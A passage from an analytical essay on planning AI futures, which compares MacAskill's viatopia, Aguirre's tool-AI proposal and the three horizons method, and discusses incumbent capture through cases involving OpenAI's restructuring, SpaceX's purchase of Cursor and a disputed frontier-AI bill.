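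MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians decide what an ideal society looks like and aim for it, but past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onward, often look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, instead solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this fails when many huge problems arrive together, because people then need some basis for choosing between options such as speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first.

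MacAskill describes viatopia using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might have its own primary goods, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also need to be able to steer, which means keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, letting better arguments win over time, and being stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

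*Mapping Positive Visions* classifies AI visions as destinations, which describe an end state, or generators, which describe conditions or processes expected to produce good outcomes. Viatopia and The Natural Step's system conditions are both generators. But The Natural Step's conditions are exclusions that must hold permanently, while MacAskill's conditions for viatopia are mostly good things to have for the time being, and it is harder to show that good things are necessary. For example, a society could probably reflect well on its values without material abundance, as long as people weren't desperate.

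The list also leaves MacAskill's own question unanswered. Speeding AI up should bring abundance sooner, and slowing it down may reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the list includes both goods without ranking them. Keeping futures open is also in tension with making the arrangements hard to overturn, because a structure that nobody can remove closes off an option. *Mapping Positive Visions* notes that advocates have to assume institutions can preserve options without creating a new form of lock-in. They also assume that what people learn by waiting outweighs the harm of the delay. That is plausible for deciding who owns other star systems, but much less so for a cancer drug.

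An earlier essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), suggests steps for putting the general idea into practice. Governments could require that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from several suppliers so that no company controls all of it. They could restrict the seizure of resources in space, where one country might turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance. New laws and institutions could expire unless renewed. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a precedent for this. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill warns that none of these ideas has been deeply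 vetted and that some may prove harmful.

### Aguirre's tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, is much more specific about what to build. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre defines the dangerous kind of AI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A driverless car has autonomy but can only drive. A program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at that task but does nothing else and runs only when someone uses it. Aguirre argues that developers should keep building tools like these and should not build systems that are strong in all three properties.

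The essay proposes policies to achieve this. Governments would track the specialised chips that AI requires and cap the computing power a developer may use at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. Companies would face strict liability for systems that combine the three properties, and regulation would tighten as the risk rises. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, has since written a scenario about a world built on tool AI.

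A legislator could start work on Aguirre's plan tomorrow, which is hardly true of viatopia. But the plan depends on a particular account of how AI works. Its caps make sense only if computing power is a reasonable measure of danger, and developers keep learning to get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable systems every year. And if companies are already selling agents that combine the three properties, the plan has to include withdrawing them from customers who rely on them.

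The proposal is also less of a detailed picture than it first appears. Its principle, "Do not combine autonomy, generality and intelligence", rules something out, much like the ban on substances that build up. The caps are a temporary way to enforce this principle, and governments could replace them without giving it up. A supporter of viatopia might accept the exclusion because nobody can take back a superintelligent system once it has escaped control, but would object to a permanent ban because it would also shut out any good future that needs such systems.

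### Three illustrative principles for AI

To see how hard the five requirements are to meet, it helps to draft some principles for AI in the way that The Natural Step's developers did, by naming mechanisms of failure and adding a "not". These three are illustrations only, and no organisation has proposed them as a set. In an acceptable AI future:

- **Stopping:** People do not depend on AI systems that they cannot stop, correct or replace.
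- **Power:** AI does not give any person or group power that others cannot check or remove.
- **Needs:** AI does not systematically deprive people of the means to meet their needs.

| Principle | Necessary? | General? | Concrete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Disputed by people who expect advanced AI to make better decisions than humans | Yes, for a hospital as much as an army | Fairly: operators can switch a system off in a drill and see what happens |
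| Power | Widely accepted in democracies, but not by every government | Yes, for companies and states | Partly: an election is an obvious check, but it is unclear what counts as one on a company's founder |
| Needs | Hard to reject | Yes | Weak: it has the same fault as The Natural Step's original social condition |

The three principles are not sufficient. A society could satisfy all of them and still be full of AI-generated lies, or treat conscious AI systems cruelly, if such systems turn out to exist. A fourth and fifth principle could cover those cases, but readers who doubt that AI can be conscious would question whether the fifth is necessary.

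The stopping and power principles also overlap. If a company's AI runs most of a country's banks and power stations, and the government cannot switch it off without causing chaos, this breaks the stopping principle. It also breaks the power principle, because the company can now refuse almost any demand. The two are still distinct enough to keep separate, since a dictator with a reliable off switch would satisfy the stopping principle, at least as worded above, while breaking the power principle. One fix is to require that the people who can stop a system answer to those it affects. This makes the stopping principle more concrete, but it also brings in most of the power principle.

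The conflicts are more serious. If developers publish their most capable models for anyone to download, power spreads, but nobody can recall the copies. If one agency can shut down any AI system in the country, stopping becomes easier, but the agency becomes a target for anyone who wants to seize control. Stopping can also conflict with needs, because some patients go without a diagnostic system during a long test of whether doctors can manage without it. MacAskill considers a similar conflict over whether a single country or project should lead the development of superintelligence. A clear leader could slow down without being overtaken, but it might also become powerful enough to make autocracy more likely. Forethought therefore prefers a leading country that spreads power across several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a fully global project.

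### Can principles produce steps at all?

Critics can argue that principles are too vague to plan with. Almost everyone opposes unchecked power, for example, but a government that wants to regulate an AI company and a company that wants to avoid regulation can both appeal to that principle. If people agree on a principle only because each reads it differently, they have only postponed their disagreement until the first decision.

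Robèrt and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that the system conditions do not list the ways people can break them or provide a way to measure exactly when somebody has. But they compare the conditions to the principle that, to avoid obesity, a person must not keep taking in more energy than they use. That principle contains no calorie counts, but they argue that it would be foolish to ignore it for that reason, or to study only how heavy a person can safely become. *Simplicity Without Reduction*, an earlier paper on the framework, calls it a compass and leaves the detailed actions to each organisation, which knows its own business.

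Robèrt and colleagues would use the principles to set the direction, then add measurements from other research to help decide what is urgent enough to do first. For example, other scientists have proposed nine planetary boundaries that mark how far people can safely push the Earth's systems, one of which is to keep carbon dioxide below 350 parts per million.

The reply works well for Electrolux, where the principle excluded a specific chemical and engineers could work out the rest. It is less convincing when people disagree about whether a step leads toward the goal. MacAskill suggests several ways to stop autocracies from dominating the world, including speeding up AI development in democracies. But MacAskill also suggests keeping options open more generally by slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems accelerate the research that produces better AI. Democracies could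 do both by building a lead and then using it to slow down. Whether they would slow down depends on rivalry and trust, and principles give little guidance to people who disagree about that.

One practical answer is to use both principles and detailed pictures, for different purposes. The Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development objects to relying on scenarios alone but accepts their use within the principles. A group could sketch several futures that satisfy the stopping principle, work out the steps for each, and discard a sketch when the technology changes. In one sketch, AI reads nearly all medical scans in 2040. Hospitals seldom need radiologists, but they satisfy the principle by paying enough of them to take over if the system fails. If training a radiologist takes about ten years, the last students who could be ready in time must start by 2030, a date the group could not work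 out from the principle alone.

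## How does the three horizons method work, and how did it grow out of corporate strategy?

The three horizons method began as advice for companies whose growth had slowed. In *The Alchemy of Growth* (1999), Baghai, Coley and White, who all worked for the consultancy McKinsey, told managers to extend and defend their core businesses, build new ones and seed options for the future, all at the same time. Futures researchers later borrowed the horizons to describe how one way of organising society gives way to another. They kept the names but changed what the chart measures, what each curve stands for and what happens to the first horizon.

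### The corporate model

McKinsey Quarterly's *Enduring Ideas* summarises the original version. Horizon one contains the core businesses that bring in most of the profit and cash, and managers try to get as much remaining value from them as they can. Horizon two contains rising ventures that could earn a lot but need considerable investment. Horizon three contains small bets such as research projects, pilot programmes and minority stakes in new businesses. For a car maker, the three horizons might contain petrol cars, a new electric model and a stake in a battery start-up, respectively.

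The chart has time along the bottom and growth in value up the side. The time axis shows how ventures mature. The battery stake, for example, might grow into a business and eventually become the core. McKinsey Quarterly warns against reading the axis as a schedule, with horizon three as something to think about in ten years. Managers have to look after all three sets from the start, because problems in the core business feel urgent and easily crowd out everything else.

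The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2019), in *The Fatal Flaw of the Three Horizons Model*, objects that horizon-three disruption can come very quickly, because rivals can build disruptive products from existing technology. They put speed ahead of completeness, scale and ease of maintenance, so an established company sees a barely finished prototype. The rivals improve and expand the product once they have customers, and by then it threatens the company's main product.

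One of Blank's examples is Airbnb. Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, reply that Airbnb has its roots in the couch-surfing of the late 1990s, started in 2008 and went public only in 2020. They call this a thirty-year journey, although their dates span little more than twenty. They also point out that the big hotel companies survived and work much as they did before. They admit that counting from the earliest signs of a change makes it look slower, so the dispute is partly about which starting date to use. A hotel manager could have done little about couch-surfing in 1998. The time available to respond began when Airbnb started taking bookings, and Blank's warning is more useful for that period.

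### From a company's growth to a system's decline

The method took on its second meaning in a British government transport project, *Intelligent infrastructure systems* (2006). The Department for Transport sponsored it, and researchers wrote eighteen reviews of the relevant science. The project looked 50 years ahead because the country was spending about £8 billion a year on transport infrastructure, some of which would last 50 to 100 years.

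This was a problem for Sharpe and Hodgson, in *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures Technology Forward Look*, because even major technology roadmaps covered only 15 to 20 years. They used the horizons to separate periods that call for different kinds of evidence. For the first decade or so, they could rely on what experts already knew how to build. For the next period, up to about 25 years out, they could look at current research but had to expect surprises. In 2004, for example, no driverless vehicle in a US military competition got further than 10 miles along a 132-mile desert course. A year later, five finished it.

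Beyond that, Sharpe and Hodgson looked at visions, which had to be plausible and consistent with known natural laws. One was the "singularity", the idea that people would invent smarter-than-human intelligence within 50 years and so cause a fundamental break in history. Sharpe and Hodgson didn't need to decide whether this was likely, because knowledgeable people believed it and were already directing their own work and their organisations' resources toward it.

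The transport project also changed the meaning of the first horizon from a profitable business to defend, as McKinsey consultants saw it, to a system in trouble. Sharpe and Hodgson concluded that limits on energy, pollution and congestion meant "life as usual" could not continue indefinitely. They warned that getting more out of existing transport systems might keep people from tackling the underlying problems.

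Hodgson and Sharpe (2007), in *Deepening Futures with System Structure*, then redefined the horizons as three orientations to the future rather than three time periods. To illustrate the change from one system to another, they describe someone who buys a house with an overgrown garden and wants a wildflower meadow. In the first year the gardener clears the brambles and sows seeds, but the weeds grow back, many of them helped by the extra light, and smother the seedlings. The gardener has to protect small patches year after year until the meadow can sustain itself. Choosing better seeds would not be enough, because the existing plants, soil and shade all favour the weeds.

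Practitioners developed the method further over the next decade. Future Stewards, a group led by Sharpe that looks after the method, credits *Seeing in Multiple Horizons* (2008), by Andrew Curry and Hodgson, with reviewing the method's current form and linking it to other futures work. Curry and Hodgson found it curious that people who study the future have so few models of change. Graham Leicester of the International Futures Forum then helped bring the method into Scottish schools. Sharpe's 2013 book, *The Patterning of Hope*, presented it as a practice for groups. In a summary of the book, Sharpe explains that the future horizons count as already present because people's behaviour now is evidence of the futures they are maintaining or creating. The 2016 paper by Sharpe and colleagues set out the workshop steps.

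| Version | Vertical axis | What a curve stands for | What happens to the first horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 1999 | Growth in value | Some of one company's businesses | Managers defend and extend it |
| Sharpe and Hodgson, 2006 | Use of technology | A society's way of using technology | It runs into limits on energy, pollution and congestion |
| Hodgson and Sharpe, 2007 | Strategic fit, or how well something suits its environment | A dominant system or a challenger | It loses fit as conditions change |
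| Sharpe and colleagues, 2016 | Prevalence, or how far a pattern dominates | A pattern of organisation, values or technology | It loses fit and gives way |

In the corporate version, the company survives and owns all three horizons, but in the later version it may belong to the system that declines. An oil company's managers might draw a third horizon in which they sell solar power, while a campaigner might draw one in which households produce their own power and the company has shrunk or no longer exists.

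Fit and prevalence can also change independently. Nearly every school might still set essays as homework, although teachers learn less from them now that a pupil can have an AI write one. A prevalence curve would still be high when a fit curve was already falling. Two people could argue about where to draw the curve without noticing that one is plotting prevalence and the other fit.

The third change is that a three horizons conversation, according to Sharpe and colleagues, starts from the recognition that the present system is losing its fit. The corporate version doesn't need this assumption, since a company can invest in new businesses while its core is healthy. In a workshop, the assumption puts anyone who thinks the present system works well at a disadvantage. A careful facilitator would ask for evidence of the decline and accept that there may be little.

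### Reading the curves

On the later version of the chart, the first horizon (H1) starts high and falls. The third (H3) starts near the bottom and eventually dominates, while the second (H2) rises and falls between them. Hodgson and Midgley, in *Bringing Foresight into Systems Thinking*, describe three moments:

- **Early:** H1 dominates but has begun to fail. People experiment with H2 innovations, and most ignore or dismiss H3.
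- **Middle:** H1 is in serious decline. H3 attracts money and people away from it, and H2 experiments multiply.
- **Late:** H3 dominates. Essential parts of H1 survive in a different role, often as basic infrastructure. In time, H3 becomes the new H1.

If electric cars replaced petrol cars, for example, the roads would remain.

The chart shows a fairly orderly handover, but Hodgson and Midgley also allow for an organisation that keeps pushing its old formula until it collapses. Hines and colleagues compared 78 old sets of scenarios with what happened afterwards and found few cases in which a new system followed a collapse. More often it followed a period in which the old system made compromises to survive. They also looked for guidance on how to tell when one horizon has given way to the next, but found nothing clear. The curves have no units and people draw them from judgement, so the points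 where they cross are not a sound basis for predicting dates.

### Five steps and a Scottish curriculum

Sharpe and colleagues illustrate the workshop with a Scottish local authority preparing for the Curriculum for Excellence, a radical departure from previous teaching. The authority had to keep its schools running well during the change.

1. **Examine present concerns.** Participants describe how the present system is losing its fit. In Scotland, adaptive teaching software and digital lessons offered new ways to organise each child's learning, which called the roles of teacher, classroom and school into question.
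2. **Explore future aspirations.** Participants describe what they would like to replace it. They wanted closer links between school and home, teachers who were also learners, and children who took more responsibility for their learning.
3. **Look for inspiring practice in the present.** Participants look for places where people already do things the new way, which practitioners call "pockets of the future in the present". The authority looked at local examples and at school systems around the world.
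4. **Identify innovations in play.** Participants list what people are trying out between the old system and the new. They found a huge number of newcomers with digital platforms, including providers of free online courses, and could not yet tell what would come of them.
5. **Decide what to keep.** Participants pick out the features of the old system that should continue within the new one.

Groups usually then discuss trade-offs, identify which innovations help bring about H3 (H2+) and which help sustain H1 (H2−), and choose actions. A first map can take only a few hours.

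Participants describe H3 before they discuss the innovations in H2 because they would otherwise tend to pick ones that repair the existing system. Describing H3 first lets them judge the innovations against the future they want. A newer facilitation guide, Capita's *Using the Three Horizons Method* (2026), keeps this order. It suggests that participants imagine what different people would hear, see and experience in an ideal future, and consider what others might not want. When they return to H2, they use the conditional to describe what each innovation could do, which helps them avoid treating an experiment as a proven success.

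Some of the ideas on the Scottish map came from the facilitators, who gave participants examples of possible changes to start the discussion. This is reasonable, but it means that a map reflects the facilitators' examples as well as the participants' own views. If facilitators bring ten examples of educational software, the group is likely to describe a future that contains a lot of software.

### Managers, entrepreneurs and visionaries

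Each horizon also stands for a way of thinking. The manager (H1) keeps services going. The entrepreneur (H2) looks for a chance to make something new work, and can fail by being too early or too late. The visionary (H3) is committed to different values and pursues them whether or not the moment is right. Hodgson and Sharpe give the example of people committed to organic farming, who look for ways to pursue it with whatever resources they can find.

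Participants often arrive with one of these mindsets and a low opinion of the others. The descriptions below draw on words people used in sessions, as reported by Sharpe and colleagues.

| Mindset | How others dismiss it | What others could value in it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A slow-moving dinosaur, a barrier to progress | Skills, resources and a heritage worth protecting |
| Entrepreneur | A parasite on investment, an obstructive compromise | Ideas, and a possible ally |
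| Visionary | Fanciful, irrelevant or impractical | Hope and a sense of direction |

Facilitators try to get people to think from the perspective of each of the three horizons. An advocate of renewable energy should consider what it is like to be responsible for keeping the power on, and a grid manager should consider what will happen if nobody prepares a replacement. Sharpe and colleagues say this worked in a commission on rural communities in Britain and Ireland, where commissioners whom others had typecast in one horizon offered important ideas from another. Many of their earlier disagreements then disappeared.

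But people can disagree without misunderstanding each other. A manager whose job doesn't exist in the third horizon may understand the visionary and still oppose the plan. In these cases, it is more useful to ask what each person has the power to do. In the transport project, participants saw that a citizen could do little about electric cars except buy one or join a campaign. An entrepreneur could raise money for new technology but couldn't build the charging network, and a minister could change policy but might need industry's support.

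### Dilemma thinking

People discussing change often pit a bad present against a good future. Dilemma thinking is a technique for avoiding this when both sides are defending something worthwhile. A company, for instance, will eventually fail unless it both runs its current business efficiently and invests in new products.

Dilemma thinking puts the two values in such a choice on axes at right angles, whereas people usually picture them at opposite ends of a line, where any step toward one is a step away from the other. With two axes, a policy can do well on both values, one or neither, and the group looks for experiments that move toward doing well on both. The rural commission considered old patterns of land ownership, which had obstructed some new uses of land and enabled others. Some estate owners had begun to produce wind or water power alongside traditional farming and forestry, and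 received large subsidies for it.

Sharpe and colleagues say that people never solve a dilemma for good but keep "re-solving" it as they learn. This approach suits values that people can combine in different amounts. It doesn't help with an exclusive choice, such as whether to release an AI model's code, which nobody can recall afterwards. Plotting two values on separate axes also doesn't guarantee that any option will do well on both.

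### How the method differs from backcasting

Three horizons and backcasting have been closely linked from the start. In the 2006 transport report, Sharpe and Hodgson described part of their work as "back-casting". British officials now use the two methods for different purposes. *The Futures Toolkit*, a guide from the Government Office for Science, lists three horizons under "What is changing?" and backcasting under "Now what do we do?"

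A three horizons group looks for places where a piece of the desired future already exists. A town without cars shows that people can live that way, and its residents can describe what went wrong, which nobody can learn from an imagined chain of events. But one town is weak evidence that a whole country would follow. Hodgson and Sharpe require little evidence for a third horizon, only that someone sees the possibility and is promoting it. Some desired futures have no working examples yet, such as electricity from commercial fusion plants, despite the money spent on research.

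Many backcasts leave out the question of what to keep. Planners who describe only the new system can easily forget something that the old one provided without anyone planning it. The hospitals that pay radiologists to stand by in case AI fails are deliberately keeping part of the first horizon.

A three horizons map helps less with timing, though, because it doesn't put the steps in order or show the latest date each one can start. Scenario planners told Sharpe and colleagues that they find it useful for framing a project at the start and shaping action at the end, and that they use other methods in between. A project on carbon pricing used three horizons to find the main unknowns, then explored them with dilemmas and scenarios before identifying pathways.

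### A short map of software work

The technology newsletter *Squishy Computer* (2026) sketches three horizons for software work. The first includes code editors, code review and tickets that assign jobs. The second covers coding assistants, with autocomplete in the old editor classed as H2− and agents that take on whole tasks as H2+. In the third, agents build, test and improve software for other agents, and some start-ups have no humans involved.

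A group could start from this and work through the five steps:

1. **Concerns:** If agents write code faster than people can read it, reviewers either hold everything up or approve changes they haven't understood.
2. **Aspirations:** People who can't program could get software that suits their needs, and engineers could concentrate on deciding what a program must do and checking that it does it.
3. **Pockets:** Some engineers already use mathematical proofs to check that critical programs meet their specifications.
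4. **Innovations:** These include coding assistants, agents that take on whole tasks and automatic testing.
5. **What to keep:** Somebody should be answerable when software fails, the team should be able to return to an earlier version, and beginners should have a way to gain experience.

The second step changes the newsletter's map considerably, because the map's third horizon is mainly a prediction. It includes the forecast that ransomware, software that locks up people's files until they pay, will be the first viable business run entirely by agents. Few people would choose that as a goal, so a group that copied the prediction into the H3 column would be planning toward a future it expects but may not want.

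Before any of this, the group has to decide what the first horizon is. If it is "people write code", agents that take on whole tasks clearly belong to the transition. But at a company where agents already write most of the code, that system has largely gone, and the first horizon might be "companies rent AI from a few suppliers, and employees approve the results". A better agent from the same supplier would then extend the present system, and the third horizon might be "companies own and control the AI they depend on".

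Hodgson and Midgley argue that agreeing on the system involves power, because it settles what counts as an improvement and for whom. An AI supplier would probably prefer the first definition, which makes its product look like the way forward, while a customer worried about rising prices might prefer the second. If the group can't agree, it can draw both maps and see which innovations fall on different sides in the two.

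## How do incumbents absorb innovations meant to replace them, and is this happening with AI?

An established system can absorb an innovation that could have displaced it, a process called capture. Sharpe and colleagues label a captured innovation H2− and one that opens the way to the third horizon H2+.

Some secondary guides swap the signs. One sentence in the 2016 paper may add to the confusion by describing H2+ innovations as helping to extend the first horizon and helping the third to emerge. The rest of the paper uses the signs consistently.

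Solar panels could be H2+ or H2−. A household with panels can sell power as well as buy it, and with cheap storage a neighbourhood might need much less from large energy companies, which would make the panels H2+. But if the energy companies control the panels, or the terms on which households sell, customers get cleaner electricity from the same suppliers and the panels are H2−. Sharpe and colleagues left the outcome open because it depends partly on who can influence the regulations.

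In the British transport project, innovations that made travel faster and more efficient counted as H2−. They relieved some problems in the short term but increased demand and emissions later. For example, if cars use 20 percent less fuel per kilometre and people drive 30 percent further as a result, total fuel use rises by 4 percent. Innovations that linked transport services to urban planning, walking and cycling counted as H2+.

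This kind of capture can happen without anyone planning it. When a journey gets quicker, for example, commuters move further out and the old pattern of travel grows. Sharpe and colleagues add that an H2− innovation isn't necessarily a mistake, since people still have to get to work while planners redesign the city.

### Five mechanisms of capture

Incumbents can also absorb an innovation on purpose. Frank Geels, who studies how technologies replace one another, distinguished four forms of power in a 2014 analysis of British electricity. Companies use instrumental power when they spend money or call on their contacts, discursive power when they shape how people talk about a problem, and material power when they improve their own technology. Institutional power comes from laws, markets and political habits that already favour them. Household solar power illustrates at least five ways companies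 can use these forms of power.

The most direct way for an incumbent to absorb an innovation is to buy the company behind it. An energy company can buy a start-up that lets neighbours sell power to one another, then close it or turn it into a service for its own customers. Most societies have rules against monopolies to limit this, but regulators would have to act while the start-up is small, when there is little evidence that it would become a serious rival.

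A company can also imitate the part of an innovation that customers like. For example, an electricity company can build a large solar farm, which gives households solar electricity without making them producers. Ford and Newell, who study power in energy transitions, argue that incumbents keep a system stable by combining resistance with accommodation, and the solar farm would be accommodation. It satisfies people who wanted clean electricity but is a defeat for those who wanted households to control their own supply.

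An incumbent that controls infrastructure can absorb an innovation without buying or copying it. Households that want to sell power need the grid, and whoever runs it can delay their connection or charge a high fee. AI start-ups similarly depend on other companies' chips, data centres and models.

Influence over regulation is often less visible. Energy companies can lobby to lower the price households get for the power they sell, and they have an advantage because officials rely on them for technical information. In regulatory capture, a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

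The fifth mechanism is framing, which affects what people think the problem is. If ministers see home solar mainly as a threat to a reliable electricity supply, large power stations look like the solution. A frame that suits an incumbent can still be partly true. For instance, when households with panels pay less towards the grid, their neighbours may have to pay more.

Geels concluded that resistance by coal, gas and nuclear producers was cancelling out the benefits of growing renewable power. He thought policymakers and many researchers expected too much from green innovation alone. On this view, a planner who wants a new system also has to plan for the decline of the old one.

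### OpenAI's change of form

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders wanted it to benefit humanity without having to earn a financial return, and some of them feared that Google would dominate AI. For them, the first horizon was advanced AI controlled by a few large technology companies.

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a subsidiary that could take investment, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests, and removed the cap on returns for the new shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent.

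OpenAI looks like a case of capture through infrastructure. It needed computing power that only very large companies could supply, and one of those suppliers, Microsoft, became a major owner. The events of November 2023 support this reading. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within a week. The board had the legal power to remove him but in practice could not enforce his dismissal.

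Defenders of the change can reply that OpenAI would have lost its influence if it had kept to its principles as a pure nonprofit. OpenAI says it raised only about $130 million in donations in its early years, which is far too little to train leading models. The Foundation appoints the company's board and held a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. Microsoft is also no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier and now competes with it for customers.

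If the first horizon is a system in which a few companies with outside investors build the most advanced AI, that system absorbed OpenAI by making it one of those companies, though the defenders are right that Microsoft itself did not absorb it. The best evidence against the claim that the system absorbed OpenAI would be a case where the Foundation overruled investors on something expensive and its decision lasted.

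### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI. Developers chose it partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). In June 2026, *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that SpaceX wanted Cursor to strengthen xAI, which makes the Grok AI models and now belongs to SpaceX.

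The change began before the sale was complete. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July. The sale closed in August, and SpaceX later renamed the tool Grok Build.

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on November 12. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, noting that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. It also said it was more accountable than before for how customers use its more capable models. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treats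 the decision as part of a feud between Altman and Musk. OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

These events can be read as capture in two steps, by two companies working against each other. A model supplier bought a tool that had made it easy to switch between suppliers. A competing supplier then showed that its control of infrastructure let it withdraw a model many of the tool's users relied on.

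The new owners describe the sale more favourably. Cursor (2026) announced that it gave the company access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, which would let it offer more capable models at lower cost. Customers have also kept most of their choice of models so far. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the command-line version now supports models from Anthropic, Google and several developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's models were still available after the November deadline, with no new end date. If the purchase helps xAI catch up with the leading developers, customers may have more good suppliers to choose from.

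The label also depends on which of the two software maps from the previous section a group uses. If the first horizon is "people write code", the purchase is H2+, because Cursor has moved from completing the next few lines to running agents that take on whole tasks, and SpaceX's money probably speeds that up. If the first horizon is "companies rent AI from a few suppliers", the purchase looks like H2−. Even then, it is easy to exaggerate what customers lost, because Cursor had always depended heavily on those suppliers' models. It made switching between them easier but was never close to replacing them.

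### The dispute over frontier-AI legislation

In 2026 some leading developers asked the US government to regulate them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and in October a bill Anthropic had written circulated in Congress. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Terry described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

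Sacks's most specific objection was to the bill's definition of a frontier model, which covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

The arithmetic supports him on this point. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $50 million today and the price of computing falls 30 percent a year. After five years the same run would cost about $8 million, which many start-ups could afford. If complying with the law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Congress could deal with this by raising the threshold over time or exempting small companies,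 so it is a reason to amend the bill, not necessarily to reject it.

Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), they considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, although the company said this wording was not precise enough and would change. Both complaints are consistent with capture, because a large developer could benefit from rules that are expensive for newcomers and from rules that require little of the developer itself.

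Supporters think the law is necessary for safety. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a company that sincerely wants to slow down has a reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. The rules would also apply first to the companies asking for them, which train the largest models. These companies have the most direct knowledge of what their systems can do, so their warnings are useful even though they are self-interested.

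Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the companies could slow down without asking for anything in return. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described fear of AI as "becoming a panic". Calling the fear a panic is also framing, as is using the phrase "regulatory capture" in place of an argument about what a law contains. Liability could also favour large companies, which can afford better lawyers and survive a large claim. It works best when a court can remedy the harm afterwards, which might be impossible after a catastrophe.

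People can want regulation and still distrust the companies that propose it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a better starting point than asking whether a company's motives are pure, because legislators can read the bill and check who chooses the evaluators, whether the duties grow with a company's size, and which existing laws it would cancel.

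### Can anyone apply the labels in advance?

Sharpe and colleagues treat H2+ and H2− as labels for a group to explore, and they admit that transformation is often visible only after it has happened. This was true of British coal. In 2014, when Geels described the old producers as resilient, coal supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity. The last coal power station closed ten years later. Gas and nuclear plants kept running, so only part of the old system collapsed.

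The labels also become circular if people call an innovation H2+ whenever it displaces an incumbent and H2− whenever it fails to, because they then only describe the result. To be useful for planning, a label has to be a prediction that could turn out wrong. A group can write down the label with a date, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change the group's mind.

Three questions have answers that people can observe early:

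- **Who owns it?** An incumbent that owns an innovation can change or close it.
- **Who can refuse it?** Capture is harder if users can leave and take their work with them, and easier if a supplier can cut them off.
- **Whose revenue does it protect?** An incumbent has little reason to let an innovation replace its main source of income.

| | OpenAI | Cursor | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
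| Who owns or controls it? | Investors and staff own most of it, and the Foundation appoints the board | SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models | Congress would decide, but Anthropic wrote the draft |
| Who can refuse it? | Customers can go elsewhere, but in 2023 the board could not make its decision last | Developers can change tools, and suppliers can withdraw their models | Nobody who trains a model above the threshold |
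| Whose revenue does it protect? | Its own and its investors' | SpaceX's, if users move to Grok | Large developers', if the costs keep rivals out, though delays could cost them sales |

These signs suggest capture for OpenAI and, more weakly, for Cursor, but they are mixed for the bill. If competitors' newest models reach Cursor's users as quickly and on the same terms as Grok for several years, the fear that Cursor would be captured was probably wrong.

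But the signs can mislead. Electrolux owned the refrigerator lines that used R134a, and the coolant protected the company's revenue, so two of the three signs suggested H2−. Yet R134a was a step toward hydrocarbons, which the company later adopted. The signs failed because no one had to displace Electrolux to reach the goal, a refrigerator that did no lasting damage to nature. Ownership and revenue are much better evidence when the third horizon is about who holds power.

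### Who is the incumbent, and is the third horizon better?

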